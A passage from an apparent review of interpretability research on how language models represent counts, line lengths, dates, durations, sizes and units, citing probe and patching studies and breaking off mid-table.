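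Neither prompt states the width, so the model must infer it from earlier lines. The first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word would have made it 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. With a limit of 52, "aluminum" would have fit, so even perfect counting leaves some doubt about whether a newline comes next. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 79%.

The calculation has three steps:

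1. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline, which gives about 42. It measures earlier lines in a similar way to estimate the width.
2. It compares the count with the width and finds that about 8 characters remain.
3. It compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write.

### Adding up token lengths

A token's initial hidden state contains information about how many characters the token has. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a character count, and they affect that count about four times as much as the MLP blocks do.

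The heads estimate the count rather than adding one character at a time. For roughly the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends only to the previous newline, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. It then gradually spreads its attention over more recent tokens. Once it ignores the newline, the line must be about eight tokens long, so its output favours a count near 40. The head also adjusts this estimate for the length of the tokens it attends to, lowering it if they are short and raising it if they are long.

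Other heads switch away from the newline at different points, so together they cover a wide range of lengths. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

### A curve in six dimensions

To study the count, Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on an early layer predicted the number of characters since the last newline with an R² of 0.985. As with other curved codes, the high R² doesn't mean the counts lie on a straight line.

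The researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among the averages. In these six directions, the averages formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix in the first three.

They also broke the hidden states into features, simpler components that a separate tool finds without being given line lengths. Ten features tracked the count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so at 50 characters both were active, and their relative strengths indicated the position more precisely than either alone. The ranges were wider for larger counts. Hidden states rebuilt from these ten features alone followed nearly the same curve.

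Classification probes trained to pick the exact count were still typically off by 5 characters. The representation becomes more precise in the following layers, as more attention heads refine the estimate.

### Why a curve helps

A model could store the count along a single direction, but neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise. If 1 is one unit from zero, 150 is 150 units away. Such large differences in size cause problems because models repeatedly rescale their hidden states, and shrinking the spacing would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

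A single direction also makes the count hard to compare with the width. An attention head scores an earlier token by computing one list of values from the current token and another from the earlier one, multiplying the lists entry by entry, and adding the results. If each list has only one entry, the score is the count times the width. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100, while 80 and 100 give 8,000, even though the second line has much more room left.

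On a circle, the score can depend on the difference instead. If the count has the angle x and the width the angle y, the head computes

cos x · cos y + sin x · sin y = cos(x − y)

Suppose each character adds 2° to the angle, and the head's weights rotate the count by another 10°. The score is then cos(2° × (width − count − 5)), which is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width.

At the other extreme, a model could give each of the 150 counts its own dimension. That would take up a lot of space in a hidden state that has to hold much other information. Neighbouring counts would also be as different from each other as distant ones, so a small error in the estimate would produce an unrelated representation.

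Six dimensions are a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar and most distant ones easy to distinguish. Because the space is limited, similarity falls as two counts move apart, becomes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced these ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled all the others. The simulation supports the argument that a rippled curve is an efficient way to pack many ordered values into a few dimensions, but it can't show that Haiku learned one for that reason.

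A model can also compare two quantities without a curve. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct can pick the larger of two numbers using a single straight direction, but its neurons make the comparison. The argument against a single direction applies mainly when the attention head makes the comparison, as in Haiku.

### Finding the end of the line

In Haiku, the hidden state of each newline contains the length of the line it ended. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate the curve for the current count. Before this rotation, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means that they are identical. Afterwards, each count is almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width, so the heads attend strongly to the previous newline when the end of the line is near.

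The output of one boundary head can be nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17, so the model uses several heads that respond most strongly at different distances. Their outputs add up to a curve on which these distances are easy to tell apart.

Late in the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, the boundary the researchers derived from averages predicted with an AUC of 0.91 whether the next token should be a newline. In the "aluminum" prompt, the feature that most strongly favours a newline has two main inputs. One is a feature that promotes the word "aluminum", and the other signals that the end of the line is close. So the model already has a candidate for the next word when it computes whether to break the line.

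### Interfering with the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the curve by deleting the curve's directions from an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but changed little elsewhere. They also deleted random directions for comparison.

They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt. In three early layers, at the last two tokens, they subtracted the average hidden state for the original count and added the average for a different count. Changing the hidden state only along the curve's six directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Replacing the estimate of the remaining space also changed whether it did.

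The count can go wrong without any change to the hidden states. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt while keeping the line lengths the same disrupted the prediction of a newline.

The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately and left it as the most likely token, but a few pairs, mostly ones common in code, had a much stronger effect. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more, which is further evidence that these heads measure the line. "@@" also distorted the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

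The study doesn't establish how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles a next word that spans several tokens.

### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in models that anyone can inspect. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and measured how often each model predicted a newline in the right place. It also trained linear probes to predict the number of characters since the last newline.

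| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe R² | Best layer | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20% across sizes | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 0.74 | 3 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64% to 75% across sizes | 0.49 | 18 | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |

Most of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B (probe R² of 0.79), had a smooth curve ordered by position. In Llama and Gemma 2, individual features also responded to limited ranges of positions, as in Haiku. The largest GPT-2 model predicted far fewer newlines than the smaller Pythia 410M, so size alone does not explain the ability. T-Tech suspects the cause is differences in the training text and in how much formatting it preserved.

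Probes on the open models were less accurate than those on Haiku and worked best in later layers. In most of the open models, three directions captured nearly all the variation among the average hidden states, whereas it took six in Haiku to reach 95%. A high R² was also a poor guide to how well a model predicted newlines. The probe worked much better on Pythia 160M than on Gemma 3 4B, but the Gemma 3 models were far better at predicting newlines.

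Part of the difference could come from the method. T-Tech used a single line width, so the characters already written and the characters remaining always added up to about 150. A probe for one can therefore succeed by detecting the other. T-Tech also didn't change the count inside the models or look for boundary heads, so it reproduced the curve but not the mechanism that uses it.

### Counting the items in a list

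Haiku breaks lines well, and wrapped text is common in training data. Models are often much worse at saying how many items a list contains when they must answer immediately. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that hidden states at the items hold a running count, which researchers can transfer to another context. Lower layers represented small counts and higher layers represented larger ones.

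In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026), some of the same researchers tested how far this running count goes. They gave models lists that repeated one word. They compared an immediate answer with a method that split the list into groups with vertical bars and had the model write a subtotal for each group.

| Model | Items | Immediate answer | Groups with written subtotals |
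|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–30 | 13% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21–30 | 49% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21–30 | 70% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 91% |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the running count restarted after each vertical bar, so the last comma in a group held that group's subtotal. Erasing the hidden states of a group's last item and comma made the model much less likely to write the correct subtotal.

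Dividing a list into groups without writing subtotals did not help the open models and often made them less accurate. For lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama's wrong answers in this condition were the size of the largest group. The researchers think the number of layers limits how far a model can count when it answers immediately. Deeper models counted further, but they were also larger and trained differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

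### Wrong answers and readable counts

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, to count the items in the same lists of 3 to 15 items. When the items were common English words, Qwen2.5 32B was always right for 10 items but only 5% of the time for 11, usually answering 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd counts with nearby even ones, while Llama 3.1 70B's errors were almost always undercounts.

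Even when the model answered incorrectly, a linear probe recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% when the training labels were shuffled. But common English words are usually single tokens, so the number of items can be estimated closely from the number of tokens in the prompt. A probe that detects the prompt's length could do well even if the model had not counted anything.

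The probe also failed outside its training range. After training on lists of 3 to 10 items, it predicted about 10 for every longer list and got none of them right. When the researchers trained it on all lengths except one between 11 and 14, it identified the missing length more than 70% of the time. If the model stored counts of any size along one straight direction, the probe should have worked past 10. A curve like the one in Haiku would fit the failure better, although the study did not test for one.

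In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the model has the count but a late MLP block keeps it from reaching the answer. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 when asked how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. A probe decoded the length of such lists with an R² above 0.99, but each word was again a single token, so list length rose with the number of tokens. The MLP block in layer 14 of 16 made 8 the leading candidate for lists of 8 to 15 words.

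The claim that this block overwrites a correct count is too strong. Just before the block acted, the leading candidate was 12 for all of these lengths, so among the longer lists Venkatesh tested, it was correct only for the one with 12 words. Removing the block's output left the model's answer for ten words at 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the output of a similar block with an average changed the answer for ten words from 14 to 11.

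Ait Hou and colleagues had little more success with a similar change. Reversing and halving the output of a late MLP block corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd counts in two Qwen models, but only about 6% in Gemma 2 27B. In Qwen2.5 32B, it made 182 correct answers wrong and corrected 84 wrong ones. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues locate the problem in the step that converts hidden states into token scores. The models make different patterns of errors, so a single cause is unlikely.

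### When the model writes the items out

Telling the models to list the items before giving the number removed nearly all of these errors. With this instruction, Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B were right at least 97% of the time in the tests by Ait Hou and colleagues.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, investigated why this helps. They hid up to 20 short records in long passages and compared models' immediate answers with their answers after written reasoning. When models answered immediately on passages of about 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across 12 groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with 20. Across all passage lengths, up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised each group's average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

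When Qwen3 8B answers immediately, its attention heads gather information from many records at once. A linear probe predicted how many records had appeared so far with an R² of 0.91, but the hidden states for different counts overlapped heavily. When the researchers assigned each state to the count whose average state was nearest, they were right only 46% of the time. Pushing hidden states along a probe's direction did not reliably change the answer as intended. When the model reasons in writing, its heads attend to one record at a time. In a comparison on passages with ten records, the states at the listed items formed much tighter groups, and the same method assigned states to the right group 98% of the time.

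In some of this reasoning, the model listed the records without numbering them, so it still had to keep its place internally. Shan and colleagues copied the hidden states from one listed item to the item before it. Qwen3 8B then skipped ahead as predicted in 24 of 30 trials, compared with none when they copied the earlier item's own states. This is evidence that the states guide the listing, but they contain the record as well as its position, so the model may have continued from the copied record without using a count.

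The final number depended on the written list. Qwen's accuracy stayed at 97% when the researchers erased the hidden states of the original records after the reasoning was complete, but fell to 1% when they erased the hidden states of the reasoning instead.

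## Dates, durations and the sizes of things

Most quantities that people write about are facts about the world, unlike a count of list items, which is a fact about the text. "1874" can name a year, which is a point in time, while "120 seconds" is a length of time. "August" is a position in a calendar that repeats every twelve months. The population of Lyon is a property of a city, and a prompt can mention Lyon without containing any number.

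A model could represent dates, durations and sizes with the code it uses for plain numbers, or with separate codes. If the same type of probe works on both numbers and months, that is weak evidence for a shared code, because researchers fit a separate probe to each. A probe trained only on numbers that also works on months is better evidence. The best evidence can come from patching, in which researchers move part of a hidden state from a sum into a question about months. If the model then answers with the month they predicted, its representations of numbers and months must be interchangeable at that point.

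### Early findings

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could recover roughly where a named place lies and when a named person lived. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the hidden states for weekdays and months form circles in calendar order. Also in 2024, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui described directions that affect the numerical properties a model expresses. Shifting a hidden state along one of these directions made a model output a later birth year or a larger population.

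A line for years and a circle for months resemble the line and cycles in the code for numbers, but similar shapes can lie along different directions. Štefánik and colleagues fitted their sinusoidal probe to all the weekdays or months except one, then tested it on the missing one. In each of six models, it identified 6 of 7 weekdays and 11 of 12 months. Its only errors were on the first item, even when the researchers reversed the list, so they suspect a flaw in the probe. Months therefore have the same kind of wave pattern as numbers, but the waves themselves may differ.

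### Six months after August

A model could work out which month comes six months after August by moving around a circle. Each month takes up 30°, so August is at 240°. Six months add 180°, and the total of 420° is one full turn plus 60°, the position of February. Or the model could add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert month 14 into February.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show that Llama 3.1 8B does the latter. The model correctly answered 82% of such questions about months that involved adding at most 12 months. It did better on weekdays (92%) and hours of the day (97%).

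The researchers first located where the model does the calculation. They searched for a small part of the hidden state that contains the starting month, then swapped that part between prompts. For example, they took October from "six months after October" and inserted it into "two months after April", which should change the answer from June to December. At the final token, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after the block, their success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer month worked almost every time. This block therefore combines the starting month with the number of months to add. Ordinary addition followed a similar pattern in the same layer.

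The researchers found a circle of months at the token for the starting month, but at the final token they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

Patching showed that the hidden state contains the ordinary sum, before it is converted to a month. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Patches of this second kind produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and would share a position on a circle of twelve months, yet they produced different numbers after patching.

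Many wrong answers came from converting the sum into the final answer rather than from the addition. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 (10 + 20), which converts to June. In 63% of the month questions that the model got wrong, patching still revealed the correct sum.

The addition also uses the same cycles as plain numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 on ordinary sums, then used them to steer answers about months. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. This generally worked, but only when they made the new values ten times as strong as the originals, so other information in the hidden state probably matters too.

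The layer 18 block relies mostly on 28 of its neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%. All the neurons that matter for months and weekdays are among these 28. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model gave more probability to the months just before and after the correct one.

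These neurons also provide some evidence of the multiplications that the Clock algorithm requires, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two values. For calendar questions, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends on the starting point and the other on the amount to add. In ordinary sums, both values depend on both numbers, which makes the calculation harder to interpret.

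The study covers one model and only questions that require counting forwards. The model might still use the circle for other questions, such as how far apart two months are. It is also unknown how the later layers convert 14 into February.

### Years and the present

A year looks exactly like a plain number. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, tested whether models treat it as one. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, then repeated the test with the word "number" in place of "year". They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance, edit distance and a measure based on how far each year is from 2025:

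same side of 2025: d(i, j) = | log |2025 − i| − log |2025 − j| |

opposite sides: d(i, j) = | log |2025 − i| + log |2025 − j| |

With base-10 logarithms, 1925 and 2015 are 1 apart because they are 100 and 10 years from 2025. The years 1825 and 1925 are only 0.3 apart, although more time separates them. The formula compresses the distant past and future, but it fails close to 2025 because it gives 2024 and 2026 a distance of zero.

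The table gives the share of the variation in year ratings that each measure explained in six of the models.

| Model | Logarithmic distance | Edit distance | Distance based on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54% | 47% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 40% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40% | 43% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 44% | 42% |

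The measure based on 2025 fitted best in 6 of the 12 models, each time by less than 10 percentage points. For plain numbers, ordinary logarithmic distance fitted best in nine models, so the word "year" seems to make a difference. But GPT-4o's ratings of plain numbers also fitted the 2025 measure best, which suggests either that it treats a number like 1995 as a year even without that word or that the measure captures something besides time.

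Li and colleagues chose 2025 as the reference year instead of estimating it from the ratings. In a separate check, they looked for the point at which a model rated neighbouring years least alike. Only five models had a fairly clear one, and it ranged from 2010 to 2024. The evidence supports a special role for the recent past better than it supports any particular year.

Probes suggest that the representation changes from layer to layer. In the Qwen2.5 models, logarithmic distance was easiest to decode in early layers. In later layers it became much harder to decode, while the 2025 measure became easier. In the larger Llama models, both were about equally easy to decode in the final layers. Li and colleagues conclude that models represent a year first as a number and then relative to the present. But they trained the probes at the last token before the rating, where late layers also contain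 the rating the model is about to write. Since the ratings are related to the 2025 measure, a probe could succeed by detecting the upcoming rating.

The training text may explain much of the effect. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that computers can compare their meanings. The lists for future years were especially similar to one another. People have written little about what distinguishes 2310 from 2350, so a model has little basis in the training text for representing them differently.

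### Dates in other formats and languages

People write full dates in many ways. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned 750 English questions into 15,000 by translating them into four more languages and writing the dates in four formats per language. Some formats used the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar. To answer the questions, models had to add time to dates, convert between time zones and put events in order.

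The researchers scored how badly each tokenizer breaks up a date, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma 3's tokenizer keeps the German month "Oktober" whole, and "10. Oktober 2034" scores 0.50. It splits the Hausa month "Oktoba" into three pieces, and "Oktoba 10, 2034" scores 0.78. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the year from each model's hidden states and measured the fit with R².

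| Language | Correlation of fragmentation with accuracy in date arithmetic | Correlation of the linear fit with average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that tokenization limits models in languages with little training text, while the internal representation of time limits them in languages with more. Arabic, which they count as a language with little training text, and Chinese, which they count as one with more, broadly fit this pattern.

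However, fragmentation can't explain why most models do worse in Hausa than in English, because every tokenizer in the study broke up ordinary Hausa dates less than English ones on average. At most, fragmentation could explain why some models handle Hausa better than others, and those models differ in many other ways. Qwen3 14B averaged 17% accuracy, while the much smaller Qwen3 4B averaged 42%, so the scores may also partly reflect how well models follow the answer format.

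The probe results are also only correlations. The years ran from 1990 to 2024, so a probe with thousands of weights had just 35 values to learn. For days and months, the linear fit was a weaker predictor of accuracy. Models may still represent them well, because a straight line can't capture a cycle in which January follows December.

### Time until an event

A phrase such as "in a decade" indicates how far away an event is without giving a date. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied this distance, the time horizon, in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. One of their sentences, about a family waiting for a child to be born, had ten versions that differed only in the time phrase, which ranged from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years".

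To find a direction for time, the researchers trained linear probes on other sentences to distinguish short horizons from long ones. They then averaged the hidden states for each of the ten horizons, measured the position of each average along this direction, and fitted the formula

position = a · log(days) + b

The fit was good in every model, with an R² between 0.905 and 0.954 averaged over layers. The probes were trained only to distinguish "short" from "long", not to produce logarithmic spacing.

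But a model that represented only the order of the ten horizons could produce nearly the same result as one that represented their logarithms. The horizons were 1 day, 1 week, 1 month, 6 months, and 1, 5, 10, 50, 100 and 500 years. Most steps multiply the time by a fairly similar factor, so the logarithms rise almost evenly, and their correlation with the ranks 1 to 10 is about 0.995.

Gupta and Shenk compared the two explanations using the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. The logarithm scored better in 97% of the layers, but its average lead in each model was only 2.6 to 4.8 points, and the researchers treat differences of up to 6 as inconclusive. The 97% figure adds little evidence, because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. A set such as 1 day, 2 days, 3 days and 100 years would be a better test,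 because rank predicts three equal steps while a logarithm predicts a much longer last step.

Two curves that are more flexible, levelling off or changing slope at long horizons, beat the logarithm by about 8 to 20 points. They have four parameters for ten data points, so they could be fitting noise. Their advantage could also come from how the researchers trained the probes, because one set of training sentences labelled "next year", "in five years", "in a decade" and "in fifty years" all simply as long.

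The models' hidden states also encoded time horizons that a sentence only implied through an activity, such as a household covering seasonal utility costs or developing an estate plan. Probes distinguished short horizons from long ones with about 99% accuracy, though usually at a later layer than when the sentence named the horizon. The models' own classifications were less accurate. Even when the sentence named the horizon, Pythia 12B was right only 63% of the time, while a probe on its hidden states reached 99%.

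Gupta and Shenk then checked whether the attention heads that contain the horizon also affect the output. They ranked the heads once by how well a probe could decode the horizon from them, and again by how much the output changed when they patched in a head's activity from a sentence with a longer horizon. For sentences that named the time, the top ten heads in the two rankings did not overlap in six of the seven models, and shared only one head in the seventh.

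The result shows that decoding accuracy is a poor guide to which heads matter, which is a useful warning for anyone who wants to monitor or change how a model represents time. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that the heads that encode the horizon are not the ones that use it. In most models, a probe could decode the horizon from a typical head with well over 90% accuracy, so the influential heads probably encode it too, even if they aren't the easiest to decode. Two random sets of ten heads would also rarely overlap, since each model has 208 to 1,600 heads.

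### Time since an event

Text can also show how long ago something happened. For *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. A model reading them could track two separate intervals, measured in sentences.

In ten models, most with 1 to 4 billion parameters, linear probes could decode how many sentences had passed since the last language switch and since the last topic change. Accuracy was 84% to 96% for language switches and 40% to 53% for topic changes, compared with 33% for guessing. Deleting the directions for one interval made that interval much harder to decode but barely affected the other. The code is still partly shared, since across six kinds of event, directions fitted to all of them together recovered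 79% as much signal as directions fitted to each kind separately.

The researchers then tried to change the interval by shifting a hidden state from one value to another. A probe decoded the new value 94% of the time. To test the effect on the output, they shifted the state from "one sentence since the language switch" to "two", which should make the model expect another switch. This had no more consistent effect than a shift of the same size along the directions for the topic interval.

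All ten models responded differently when the language changed every four sentences instead of every three, so their predictions did depend on this interval. The researchers could decode the duration, and even rewrite it, without controlling what the models did. But they changed only one token in a middle layer, so the models may use timing information from another layer or directly from earlier sentences.

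### Sizes of things

To judge that a camel is larger than a mouse, a model needs facts that aren't in the prompt. *oLMpics* (2019) had RoBERTa-large, an early language model, choose "larger" or "smaller" to complete sentences comparing the sizes of two objects. It mostly made mistakes when the objects were similar in size, as would be expected if it had a rough estimate of each object's size. But when one of the objects was the sun, it mostly chose "larger" regardless of the rest of the sentence, so it may have relied partly on words that people associate with great size.

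*How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (2025) trained probes on individual attention heads to predict whether a word, concrete or abstract, names something big or small. These labels are much cruder than magnitudes. An elephant and a planet are both big, so a probe can succeed without any information about how much their sizes differ.

Heinzerling and Inui's directions for birth years and populations come closer to representing magnitude, but a model may not encode a city's population the same way it encodes a written number. The population direction could represent a general impression of how large a city is, which later layers turn into a figure. Researchers could test this by training a probe on written numbers and applying it to city names, or by patching between the two, as Feucht and colleagues did with sums and months.

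### Units

A unit changes the magnitude of a numeral without changing the numeral itself. For example, 110 is larger than 1.2, but 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* describes how Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters compare lengths and masses. It measures how close a comparison is by the quantity margin:

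margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r is the number and s is the size of its unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with base-10 logarithms, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04. The negative sign means the second length is greater. Accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero and dropped sharply as it approached zero. Accuracy was also lower when one quantity was metric and the other imperial.

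A model could convert both quantities to a common scale and compare the results, or it could compare the numbers and the units separately, then weigh one comparison against the other. With exact logarithms, both methods give the same answer because they add the same four terms in a different order. They can give different answers if the separate comparisons are crude, for example if a model comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres represents only that 110 is greater than 1.2 and that a metre is longer than a centimetre.

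To find out which description fits, the researchers used simple formulas to predict the output margin, here the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two possible answers. The table shows the share of the variation in output margin that each formula explained for metric lengths in Qwen3 4B. Close comparisons have a quantity margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
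|---|---|---|
| The quantity margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The quantity margin hardly varies among close comparisons, so it was bound to explain less there. But the last row shows that two yes-or-no facts, which are not enough to determine the correct answer, accounted for most of the model's preferences in these cases. Changing the parts of the hidden state related to number and unit differences also steered answers more effectively than changing the parts related to a common scale. Separate crude comparisons therefore explain these models' answers better than a common scale does, at least for length and mass.

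A model can understand that "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" last equally long without giving them the same representation. Suppose a hidden state has one entry for the base-10 logarithm of the number and another for that of the unit in seconds. The first phrase is then (2.08, 0) and the second (0.30, 1.78). The pairs differ, but both add up to 2.08, so a later layer that added the entries would treat the two durations alike. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on each entry would also decode the same duration from both, even if the model never added them. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model has a shared representation.

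If a model represents "2 minutes" and "120 seconds" as the same duration, their hidden states should be interchangeable when only the duration matters. Replacing one with the other shouldn't change whether the model classifies the duration as longer than 90 seconds. A change to the hidden state that turns 2 minutes into 3 should also turn 120 seconds into 180. The two states should still differ in some way, because the model may have to repeat the phrase as written.

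Gupta and Shenk's sentences can't show whether models represent the same duration similarly when it is written in different units, because they include "in a decade" but not "in ten years" or "in 120 months". Cacioli's experiments did mix units, and hidden states clustered partly by unit. In the length and mass experiments, even writing "meter" instead of "m" affected accuracy, although it changes neither the number nor the length.

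## When the answer contradicts the internal comparison

When a model ranks two numbers wrongly, the correct comparison may still be in its hidden states. Yuchi and colleagues tested this with their pairs of numerals in different notations.

### Seven models, two notations

The researchers generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with 2 to 9 digits, converted one number in each pair to scientific notation, and kept 1,600 pairs for the final test. Each question had the form "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?" and followed one solved example. They also trained a classification probe to predict which number was larger from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, both for the model's answers and for the probe's predictions.

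| Model | Written answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |

Models with more accurate probes did not necessarily give more accurate answers. Llama 2 had the second most accurate probe, yet its answers were barely better than guessing. Written answers also got worse as the numbers got longer, while the probes stayed accurate.

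GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini answered 92.1% correctly. Both made mistakes at every ratio between the two numbers, but most often on close pairs. Outsiders can't probe these models, so they can't check whether the models internally represented the correct comparison when they answered wrongly.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on mixed-notation comparisons. The nearest test is in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), which covers 44 combinations of basic number tasks and notations, including comparison and scientific notation. GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.2% on numbers of familiar length, but these averages also include arithmetic and digit manipulation, so they are weak evidence about comparison.

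Notation still affects the accuracy of some recent open models, at least in addition. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested models on 1,000 additions of large volumes, each written once with plain numbers and once in scientific notation. Scientific notation lowered the accuracy of two compressed versions of Qwen3.5 9B by 10 and 11 percentage points, though some of that loss may come from replies that reached a length limit. GPT-OSS 20B lost about 1 point, and Mistral Small 4 lost nothing.

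### Telling 570 from 580

A model could in principle compare 5.7 × 10^2 with 580 by working out the size of each number and checking which is greater. The two numbers differ by only 0.025 on a log₂ scale. The magnitude probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained on Mistral 7B had a median error of 2.3%, or about 0.033 on the same scale. An upward error of that size would turn 570 into 583 and reverse the order.

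If the errors for the two numbers were independent and normally distributed, comparing the decoded sizes would give the right order about 64% of the time. In practice, this method did worse on close pairs. Its accuracy began to fall when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and it was no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%. The median error does not reflect the size of the largest errors, which may explain the difference.

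A probe that ranks such pairs reliably must therefore use something more precise than these two readings. In four of the seven models, the classification probe was much more accurate on close pairs than comparing the decoded sizes. Yuchi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the log ratio of the two numbers, log₂(a/b), from the last token of the prompt. In every model and at every ratio, it ranked pairs better than comparing the separately decoded sizes did. The hidden state at the end of the prompt therefore contains more information about the comparison than the probes recovered at the two numerals.

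Probes could read magnitudes accurately only after several layers, and the comparison even later. For numerals in scientific notation, magnitude probes worked best near the top of the model. Yuchi and colleagues suspect that the information appears too late for the model to use it in its answer. Consistent with this, models whose first three layers gave better probe results also answered more accurately. But this correlation is based on seven models, and two of them scored about 50% because they nearly always repeated the second number.

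Decimals and scientific notation also don't seem to share a single code for magnitude. A probe trained on both had an R² above 0.998, but one trained only on decimals reached 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals.

### Training on the comparison

Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them further on this one task, using 8,000 pairs. In one version, training rewarded only the correct written answer. In the other, it also rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read the comparison. The second version minimised

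L = L(text) + 0.02 · L(probe)

where L(text) measures how badly the model predicts the answer text, and L(probe) measures how badly a probe about 90% of the way through the layers predicts which number is larger.

| Model | Fine-tuned on answers | Fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|
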